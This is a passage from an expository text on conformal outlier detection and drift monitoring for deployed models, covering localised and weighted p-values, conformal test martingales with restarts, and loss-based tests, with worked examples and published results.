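$$e = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n+1}{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge t\}} & \text{if its score is at least } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The expected total of these numbers over all the familiar inputs is at most $m$, which is enough for the guarantee even though the numbers are not quite e-values individually.

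Suppose there are 999 calibration examples, 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, and that no calibration score reaches the threshold in any of ten splits. Each split then gives an input 1,000 if it passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. To flag 20 inputs, the procedure requires each of them to average at least $1{,}000/(20 \times 0.1) = 500$ across the splits, so each must pass in at least five. An input that passes by chance in only one or two splits is not flagged.

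Bashari and colleagues combined this method with AdaDetect and compared it with AdaDetect alone, running each 100 times on the same artificial data. Averaging over ten splits made the results more consistent. The combination also found more outliers and raised fewer false alarms when the outliers were easy to detect, but AdaDetect alone found more on average when they were hard to detect. Lee and colleagues explain that averaging weakens the evidence for all but the strongest outliers, because some splits give the weaker ones a value of 0. The method also takes about ten times as much computation as a single split.

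### Comparing an input with similar ones

An input can be ordinary overall but unusual in its context. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bicycle rental service where demand peaks at about 8:00 and 18:00. A rental count that is normal at 18:00 may be very unusual in the middle of the night.

A localised p-value allows for this by giving more weight to calibration examples from similar circumstances. In *Conditional Testing Based on Localized Conformal p-values*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) define it as

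$$p = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge s\} + \xi\, w_0}{\sum_i w_i + w_0}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge s\}$ is 1 if the calibration score is at least as high as the new one and 0 otherwise, $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $w_0$ is the weight of the new input. The weights measure closeness to a point chosen at random near the new input. This random choice makes the p-value exactly valid. If the weights were centred on the new input itself, that input would always get the highest weight, so the p-value would be only approximately valid.

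Localising helps when the spread of the scores varies between inputs. If rental forecasts are usually within 5 bicycles at night but can be off by 100 at rush hour, an error of 40 at night is ordinary compared with all the calibration errors but extreme compared with the nighttime ones. Localising is similar to calibrating each class separately, except that the groups have no sharp borders.

Localised p-values have two drawbacks. They lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs to guarantee false discovery control, so the 2025 paper restores the guarantee by adding a step that removes some of the flagged inputs. They also rely on fewer examples for each comparison. If only 100 of 2,400 calibration hours are close to the hour in question, the p-value is about as coarse as one from a calibration set of 100. The 2026 paper reduces this problem by also using the new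 inputs to estimate which scores are normal in a given context. Its proof of false discovery control assumes that the contexts, such as the hours of the day, have the same distribution as in the calibration data.

Context can also indicate where outliers are likely, since cyberattacks, for example, may cluster at certain hours. The method in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) divides each p-value by a weight, learned from the batch itself, that is larger where outliers seem more common. To control the false discovery rate, it pairs every new input with a familiar example and gives both the same weight. If the new input is also familiar, it is equally likely to look stranger or less strange than its partner, so the number of familiar examples that look stranger than their partners estimates the number of false alarms.

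This requires one extra familiar example for each new input, in addition to the training and calibration sets. The estimate also adds 1 to the number of false alarms, so at a target of 10% the method can only flag either no inputs or at least ten.

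## Detecting drift in a stream, and allowing for harmless change

A slow drift may never produce an input strange enough to flag. Suppose a camera ages so that 60% of its images have p-values below 0.5, instead of 50%, with the p-values spread evenly within each half. Among 1,000 images, the number with p-values of 0.01 or less rises from about 10 to about 12, which could easily be chance. But about 600 images have p-values below 0.5. Without drift, we would expect 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't help here, because the drift is visible only across the whole collection.

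Counting the p-values below 0.5 would reveal the drift if someone had decided beforehand to check only once, after 1,000 images. But a monitor checks after every image, and *Betting on Moments* warns that repeating an ordinary test raises its false-alarm rate.

### Betting against the p-values

Conformal test martingales solve this problem by treating the test as a gambling game. They use online p-values, which compare each new example with all the examples so far and then add it to the reference examples. With random tie-breaking, the p-value of the $n$-th example is

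$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : s_i > s_n\} + \xi_n\,\#\{i \le n : s_i = s_n\}}{n}.$$

If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Given the first $n$ examples without their order, each is equally likely to have come last, and $p_n$ depends only on which one did. The others are still in random order, so the earlier p-values are uniform whichever example came last. P-values computed from one fixed calibration set are not independent.

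A gambler who starts with a capital of 1 can bet that the p-values are not uniform. Before each p-value arrives, the gambler chooses a betting function $f$, which is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. When the p-value $p$ arrives, the gambler multiplies the capital by $f(p)$. Under exchangeability the bets are fair, so the expected capital after any bet equals the capital before it. A process with this property is called a martingale.

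Ville's inequality implies that, under exchangeability, the probability that the capital ever reaches a level $c$ is at most $1/c$. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches $c$. Fair bets can't raise the expected capital above 1, but the gambler ends with at least $c$ whenever the level is reached, so $c$ times the probability of reaching it is at most 1. If the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is therefore at most $\alpha$, however long it runs. To keep this probability to at most 5%, the alarm level is 20.

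One possible bet is $f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}$, which pays off when p-values are small.

| p-value | Capital multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Four p-values of 0.05 in a row multiply the capital by 25, which is enough to raise an alarm even though none of the four inputs is very unusual on its own.

The choice of bet affects how well the alarm detects drift, but not its validity. The power bet fails on the ageing camera because the drift produces too few very small p-values, so the capital shrinks by about 12% per image. A better bet for this drift multiplies the capital by 1.2 when the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.8 otherwise. The capital then grows by about 2% per image and reaches 20 after about 150 images. No other bet makes the capital grow faster on average here, because this one matches the new distribution of the p-values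 exactly. Its average logarithmic gain equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and the old distribution.

Since nobody knows the drift in advance, a gambler can divide the capital among several bets. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) notes that genuine martingales are easy to combine because their average is also a martingale. But no combination of bets can detect a change that leaves the p-values uniform, as in conformal blindness.

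### The Simple Jumper

A standard strategy is the Simple Jumper, which *Retrain or not retrain* uses throughout. It splits the capital equally among three accounts. One bets on small p-values and multiplies its money by $1.5 - p$, one bets on large p-values and multiplies its money by $0.5 + p$, and one doesn't bet. Before each new p-value, the strategy pools 1% of the money from each account and divides it equally among the three. This keeps some money in each account, so the strategy can switch between bets if the drift changes direction.

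The Simple Jumper needs 12 p-values of 0.05 in a row to reach a capital of 20, compared with four for the power bet, but it loses much less when nothing has changed. In 100,000 simulations of a million uniform p-values each, its median final capital was $10^{-1720}$, a loss of about 0.4% per input. The power bet typically loses about 18% per input.

Vovk and colleagues tested the Simple Jumper on the chemical measurements and quality ratings of Portuguese wines. They trained models to predict the ratings of 1,000 white wines, ran the martingale on 1,000 more, and then switched to red wines. With an alarm level of 100 and a neural network's signed prediction error as the score, the alarm came after a median of 55 red wines. A random forest took 70 wines with the signed error but 222 with the absolute error, presumably because the errors on red wines tend to have the same sign. The alarm came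 fastest, after 29 wines, when the score was the distance from a wine's measurements to those of the nearest training wine. This score doesn't use the ratings.

The distance score was the fastest, but it can't show whether the model's predictions have become worse. If a model still predicts well on a new mix of inputs, scores based on its errors need not change. *Retrain or not retrain* considers this sensible because the model doesn't need retraining. In the wine data, the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines, and its martingale also grew fastest.

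### What a long quiet period does

Losses before a change make the change harder to detect. After 100 familiar inputs, the power bet typically leaves a capital of about 0.000000004. An alarm then takes about 28 p-values of 0.05 in a row instead of four. (The expected capital is still 1, because very rare streams produce enormous winnings.)

Two older procedures from industrial quality control avoid this problem by measuring how much the capital has grown since some earlier time. If $S_n$ is the capital after $n$ inputs, their statistics are

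$$\gamma_n = \max_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \psi_n = \sum_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i}.$$

The first, CUSUM, is the capital of a gambler who started with 1 at the best possible moment in hindsight. The second, Shiryaev–Roberts, is the total capital of many gamblers, one of whom starts with 1 before each input. Neither procedure has to store the whole history, since

$$\gamma_n = \frac{S_n}{S_{n-1}}\max(\gamma_{n-1}, 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \psi_n = \frac{S_n}{S_{n-1}}(\psi_{n-1} + 1).$$

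*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) explains that standard versions of these procedures make strong assumptions about the data distributions before and after the change, which are usually unknown. The conformal versions assume only that the data before the change are exchangeable.

### Two kinds of false-alarm guarantee

Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts keep receiving fresh starts, so they may eventually raise one on an endless stream. For an alarm level $c$, they instead guarantee that the average number of inputs before a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least $c$.

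The reason is easiest to see for Shiryaev–Roberts. Its gamblers bring in one new unit of money per input and their bets are fair, so their expected total after $n$ inputs is $n$. The alarm is raised when the total reaches $c$, which therefore takes at least $c$ inputs on average. CUSUM uses the largest amount held by any one gambler instead of the total, so it never raises an alarm earlier.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that no procedure can offer both a finite average run length and a limit below 100% on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If there is any chance that the alarm never sounds when nothing has changed, the average time to a false alarm is infinite. Which guarantee to choose depends on the consequences of a false alarm. One every few months is tolerable if someone only has to glance at a dashboard, but even one may be unacceptable if it means needlessly withdrawing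 a medical system.

A procedure can also have a long average run length even if it often raises false alarms early. For example, one that raises an alarm immediately in half of its runs and after two million inputs in the other half has an average run length of one million. *Retrain or not retrain* simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with the Simple Jumper and an alarm level of one million. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million inputs, but a quarter of the runs raised one within 320,000 inputs.

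A compromise is to limit the probability of a false alarm over the model's planned lifetime. In the same paper, a CUSUM alarm level of 400,000 produced a false alarm within a million inputs in 0.82% of simulations. This approach suits a company that already plans to retrain its model after a million inputs and would retrain earlier only if the evidence is strong.

### Restarting from every past time

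The detection delay is the number of inputs between a change and the alarm. In September 2026, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that for an ordinary conformal test martingale, this delay can grow in proportion to the number of inputs before the change. In one of their examples, log-capital falls by 0.041 on average with each familiar input and rises by at most 0.459 with each input after the change. If no alarm has sounded before the change, recovering the losses takes at least about 9% as many inputs as came before it, or about 90,000 after a million familiar inputs.

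They also show that CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can be slow to detect a change when the bet is poorly suited to it. In their example, the delay grows at least as fast as the square root of the guaranteed average run length, while a better method's delay would grow only logarithmically.

Their solution combines restarts with a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It divides one unit of capital among infinitely many gamblers. The $k$-th gambler receives a share $w_k$, holds it as cash until the $k$-th input, and then starts betting. The monitor adds up the capital of the gamblers who have started betting and raises an alarm when the sum reaches $1/\alpha$. Because no money is added, the total capital, including the waiting cash, is a martingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas call this total a conformal e-process, to distinguish it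 from ordinary conformal test martingales. Its value at any stopping time is an e-value.

The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, but has only a small share to bet with. Since the shares must add up to 1, they have to shrink over time. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend

$$w_k = \frac{1}{\ln(e+k-1)} - \frac{1}{\ln(e+k)},$$

which shrinks only slightly faster than $1/k$. Making up for the small share therefore takes extra growth of only about $\ln T$ in log-capital, where $T$ is the number of inputs before the change.

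The next table shows how many consecutive p-values of 0.05 trigger an alarm with the power bet. For the restarted bets, it counts only the gambler who starts right after the change, so the true number may be slightly smaller. The CUSUM figure is also an upper limit.

| Familiar inputs since betting began | One martingale, alarm at 20 | Restarted bets, alarm at 20 | CUSUM, alarm at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
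| 0 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 100 | about 28 | 14 | 12 |
| 10,000 | about 2,400 | 21 | 12 |

The first two methods have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM guarantees only that the first false alarm comes after at least 10,000 inputs on average.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a fuller version of their method has a delay of about

$$\frac{\ln T}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0)},$$

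where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence of the new distribution $P_1$ from the old distribution $P_0$. This version also learns from earlier ranks which positions have become more common, and it bets on those. As $T$ grows, no method with the same limit on false alarms can have a shorter delay to leading order.

The result applies only to late changes because an early change leaves too few old examples for comparison. If the distribution changes after ten inputs and then stays the same, the stream looks almost like one that followed the new distribution all along. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method that works for all distributions is guaranteed to detect such a change, however long the stream runs.

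### A speed-up of about 350 times

They also simulated streams of normally distributed values with variance 1 and a mean that jumped from 0 to 1.2. For each change time, they ran 50 streams and watched each for five times as long as the quiet period before the change. In the median delays below, a missed change counts as the longest observable delay.

| Inputs before the change | Ordinary martingale, median | Restarted, median | Changes detected by the restarted method |
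|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,250 (limit) | 1,250 (limit) | 28% |
| 500 | 2,500 (limit) | 37.5 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 (limit) | 37 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 (limit) | 34.5 | 100% |

The ordinary martingale detected none of the changes in these settings. Restarting did not improve the median at 250 inputs, but it was about 350 times faster at the latest change plotted.

That figure is a poor guide to the typical speed-up because it depends on when the researchers stopped watching, which set the delay recorded for the ordinary method. The bet, $0.15\,p^{-0.85}$, was also unusually aggressive. It typically reduces the capital to about a third with each familiar input, so a martingale that never restarts soon has almost nothing left. The Simple Jumper loses only 0.4% per familiar input. The simulation shows that restarts can make a bet useful after a quiet period when it would otherwise be useless.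 It did not test the version that learns from earlier ranks.

### When strange inputs become the new normal

Online p-values have another weakness that restarting the bets doesn't fix. Each new input joins the reference examples, so after a change, new inputs are increasingly compared with others that also arrived after it.

Suppose there are 1,000 old examples and every new input scores higher than all of them. The first new p-values are close to 0. After 1,000 new inputs, half of the reference examples are new, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and about 0.5. The power bet gains on average only while new inputs make up less than 68% of the reference examples, so after about 2,100 new inputs it starts to lose again, even though the data still come from the new source.

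A change this large would raise an alarm long before then, but a small one may not. *Retrain or not retrain* shows the effect in the wine data, where one martingale stopped growing about 900 red wines after the change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tested 50 conformal test martingales on a shift that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction detected it, even when they had run on some familiar data before the shift.

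### Comparing with a fixed reference set

One remedy is to compare every input with the same old examples. The p-values are then no longer independent, and a reference set that happens to be unrepresentative can make the gambler's capital grow even when the data have not changed.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a solution by Shaer and colleagues, which taxes every bet. With $n$ reference examples, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin

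$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

that covers the error in all the p-values at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a stake $\eta$ between −1 and 1, where a negative stake bets on small p-values, the capital is multiplied by

$$1 + \kappa\left(\eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2}) - |\eta|\,\epsilon\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon}.$$

The gambler pays the tax $\kappa|\eta|\epsilon$ whatever the p-value is, and so can't profit on average from an unlucky reference set within the margin. The overall probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\delta$, or 9.75% if $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%.

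The margin also hides small changes. With 1,000 reference examples and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.043, so the average p-value has to move more than 0.043 away from 0.5 before the bets make money on average. The ageing camera moves it to 0.45, which exceeds the margin by only 0.007. With 500 reference examples the margin would be 0.061, and these bets would lose money on average after the drift, however long the monitor ran.

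Before a change, the tax slowly drains the capital unless the gambler stops betting. To limit this, Shaer and colleagues ignored small stakes and waited before the first bet, which requires the user to choose several settings. Liu and colleagues replaced these settings with restarts in October 2026. They treat a bet as an investment in three assets: cash, a bet on large p-values and a bet on small ones. Before every input, they start a new portfolio with a small share of the original capital, much as in Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's method.

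In their simulations with 1,000 reference examples, the mean of the scores jumped by one standard deviation. The earlier method's median delay was 24 inputs when the change came immediately, but 216 when it came after 4,000 familiar inputs. Across the simulated settings, the new method's delay grew by only about 2 to 4 inputs each time the familiar period before the change became 2.7 times as long. They also monitored a classifier's uncertainty on 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones. The median delay was 51 photographs for the new method and 245 for the earlier one. This improvement of two to five times probably shows what restarts add better than the 350 above, because here the competing methods adapted their bets.

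### An exact alternative to the tax

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on each other. A reference set of $n$ scores creates $n+1$ gaps into which a new score can fall, counting the spaces below the lowest and above the highest. If $N_j$ earlier inputs have fallen into gap $j$ and nothing has changed, the $t$-th input falls there with probability

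$$\pi_j = \frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}.$$

With nine reference scores, the first input has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring above all nine. If it does, the chance for the second input rises to 2 in 11, because the first result suggests that high scores are more common than the reference set implied. If 30 of the first 90 inputs score above all nine, the chance for the next is 31%. If the betting odds still assumed 10%, a gambler could win a lot of money without any drift, just because the reference scores happened to be low.

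Kuang and Xia multiply the capital by $q_j/\pi_j$, where $q_j$ is the probability the gambler gave to the gap that occurred. This is a fair bet, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a capital of 20 is at most 5%. This guarantee holds on average over reference sets, whereas the tax gives a guarantee for each reference set within the margin.

Their method reached 80% detection sooner than that of Shaer and colleagues in all the simulated settings they took from the earlier paper. But a fixed reference set doesn't prevent dilution. If the change comes at the start, the average signal after $t$ inputs shrinks in proportion to $(n+1)/(n+t)$, where $n$ is the number of reference examples. With 1,000 reference examples, it has halved by about the 1,000th input. A growing reference set dilutes old examples at practically the same rate. The signal shrinks because the predicted probabilities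 have to allow for an unrepresentative reference set, which looks much the same as a lasting change in the data. Kuang and Xia prove that, for a fixed number of reference examples, there is an upper limit on the power of any method with such a general guarantee.

### Changes that leave the average p-value alone

The Simple Jumper and the taxed bets respond to changes in the average p-value, so they can miss a change that leaves the average the same. For example, if the score is a signed prediction error and errors grow equally in both directions, p-values near 0 and near 1 both become more common, but their average stays at 0.5.

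*Betting on Moments* adds bets based on Legendre polynomials, a family of curves with increasing numbers of bends. The second-degree bet can multiply the capital by

$$1 + (6p^2 - 6p + 1),$$

which is 2 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. P-values of 0.02 and 0.98 together multiply the capital by about 3.5. The Simple Jumper's bet on small p-values would gain on the first and lose more on the second, for a combined factor of 0.77. Higher degrees can detect lopsided or more complex changes. Kuang and Xia likewise offer a separate bet on changes in spread, and it detected symmetric shifts that the taxed method almost never did.

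Combining several degrees can take a lot of computation. With four degrees and five possible stakes for each, the Product Legendre Jumper has to track 625 combinations. The Variational Legendre Jumper adapts each degree separately, so it tracks only 20 stakes, with little loss of power.

The table compares the work needed to update the evidence for the $t$-th input. It leaves out computing the score and finding its rank.

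| Method | Approximate updates for input $t$ |
|---|---|
| Simple Jumper | 3 to 5 |
| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | 1, plus those of the underlying bet |
| Product Legendre Jumper, four degrees | 625 |
| Variational Legendre Jumper, four degrees | 20 |
| Kuang and Xia, $n$ reference examples | $n$ |
| Liu and colleagues | $t \ln t$ on average |
| Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, with learned ranks | $t^2/2$ |

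At the 10,000th input, the last method needs about 50 million updates. Restarts with a single fixed bet are much cheaper, because every active gambler's capital is multiplied by the same number. If $S_t$ is now their total capital, then

$$S_t = f(p_t)\,(S_{t-1} + w_t),$$

which takes one update per input however long the stream is.

### Weighting the past to match an expected change

All these alarms respond to any loss of exchangeability that shows in the p-values, even a harmless one. Exchangeability can fail without drift, for example when consecutive video frames resemble each other, so *Retrain or not retrain* suggests adding new examples in shuffled batches. It can also fail because of a real change that the user expects, such as more night-time images in winter.

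*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) allows for an expected change in the inputs by weighting the calibration examples. If $r(x)$ is the old density of the inputs and $q(x)$ the new one, each example gets the weight $w(x) = q(x)/r(x)$. The weighted p-value of a new input $x$ with score $s$ is

$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge s\}}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

Ordinary p-values count all examples equally because each is equally likely to have come last. After the inputs change, an example's chance of having come last is proportional to its weight, which is higher for examples that are more common in the new data. If the score uses labels, the relation between labels and inputs must stay the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for label shift that weights examples by class.

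Suppose that 80% of a car's images used to come from daytime and 20% from night, but now half come from each. Day images get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and night images a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The calibration set has eight day images with scores below 4 and two night images with scores of 5 and 7. A new night image scores 4.5. Its ordinary p-value is 3/11, or 0.27, and its weighted p-value is

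$$\frac{2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5}{2.5 + 8 \times 0.625 + 2 \times 2.5} = \frac{7.5}{12.5} = 0.60.$$

The image no longer looks unusual. With only two kinds of image, separate calibration sets for day and night would also work. Weights are more useful when inputs change gradually, for example when a hospital's patients become younger.

Weighting makes the p-values less precise. In this example, a night image that scores higher than every calibration image gets a p-value of 0.2 instead of 0.09. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes results more variable. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 6.4 for the ten calibration images.

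The greater risk is that the weights are wrong, because users nearly always have to estimate them. One way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. In *CONFHIT*, Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026) use such weights to test computer-generated molecules, and they stress that their method depends on accurate estimates.

Errors in the weights can hide the inputs that a monitor should catch. Suppose the calibration set is ten fog-free images with a total weight of 10, and an image taken in thick fog gets an estimated weight of 1,000. Even if the foggy image has the highest score, its p-value is 1,000/1,010, or 0.99, because its own weight counts toward the p-value and is much larger than the others combined. The formula is working as intended, since ten fog-free images provide almost no evidence about how strange a foggy one should look. But someone could easily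 mistake the high p-value, which comes from that lack of evidence, for a sign that the image is familiar.

### Separating mild changes from serious ones

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies weighted p-values to streams. It runs two martingales side by side. The first uses only the inputs, while the second uses weighted p-values of the prediction errors and so needs the true labels. When the first detects a change, the system starts to estimate weights and adapts the second to the new inputs.

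The paper's running example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the model still works well, because the training data contained many of them and their risk is easier to predict. If much older patients arrive, the model has too few similar training cases to rely on. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the ages stay the same but the risk at a given age changes. The two martingales together suggest which of these has happened.

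| Inputs alone | Weighted errors | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change detected |
| Alarm | No alarm | A mild change in the inputs, which the weights can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in the inputs too large for the weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in the relation between inputs and labels |

These diagnoses are based on patterns and can be wrong. If older patients and a new microbe arrive together, both martingales may raise an alarm, and the system will attribute the change to the inputs alone. The third row also depends on how the weights are estimated, since very large weights can hide strange inputs, as in the fog example. Prinster and colleagues have added an assumption that earlier versions of their theory wrongly left out, and they say the correction doesn't affect their experimental results.

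### Testing for harm directly

A user who mainly wants to know whether a model has become worse can test its loss instead of the p-values. The loss measures how bad a prediction is, for instance 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the average loss has risen significantly above its level on the original data, and ignore changes that keep the loss acceptable. They show that conformal test martingales in general don't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

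Suppose a classifier used to make errors on 10% of inputs and the user will tolerate 15%. The test raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the current error rate exceeds 15%. If the test is run once, at a planned time, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 150 labelled inputs when the observed error rate is 25%, but about 3,700 when it is 17%. A test that can raise an alarm at any time needs somewhat more. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more, so the most harmful changes are the quickest to detect.

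A test is also slow to detect late changes if it averages over all inputs since deployment, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). Suppose the same classifier has made errors on 10% of 10,000 inputs when its error rate jumps to 30%. The overall average passes 15% only after another 3,333 inputs.

The main obstacle is the need for labels. Liu and colleagues note that labels usually arrive late or not at all, so they monitor inputs to get an earlier warning. An evaluator's rising rejection rate can also serve as a warning, though a rougher one without a limit on false alarms. A user can label a fresh sample whenever the input monitor raises an alarm, then test whether the loss has increased. This saves labels during quiet periods, but some routine labelling is still necessary, because a new microbe that affects patients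 of the usual ages would never trigger the input alarm.
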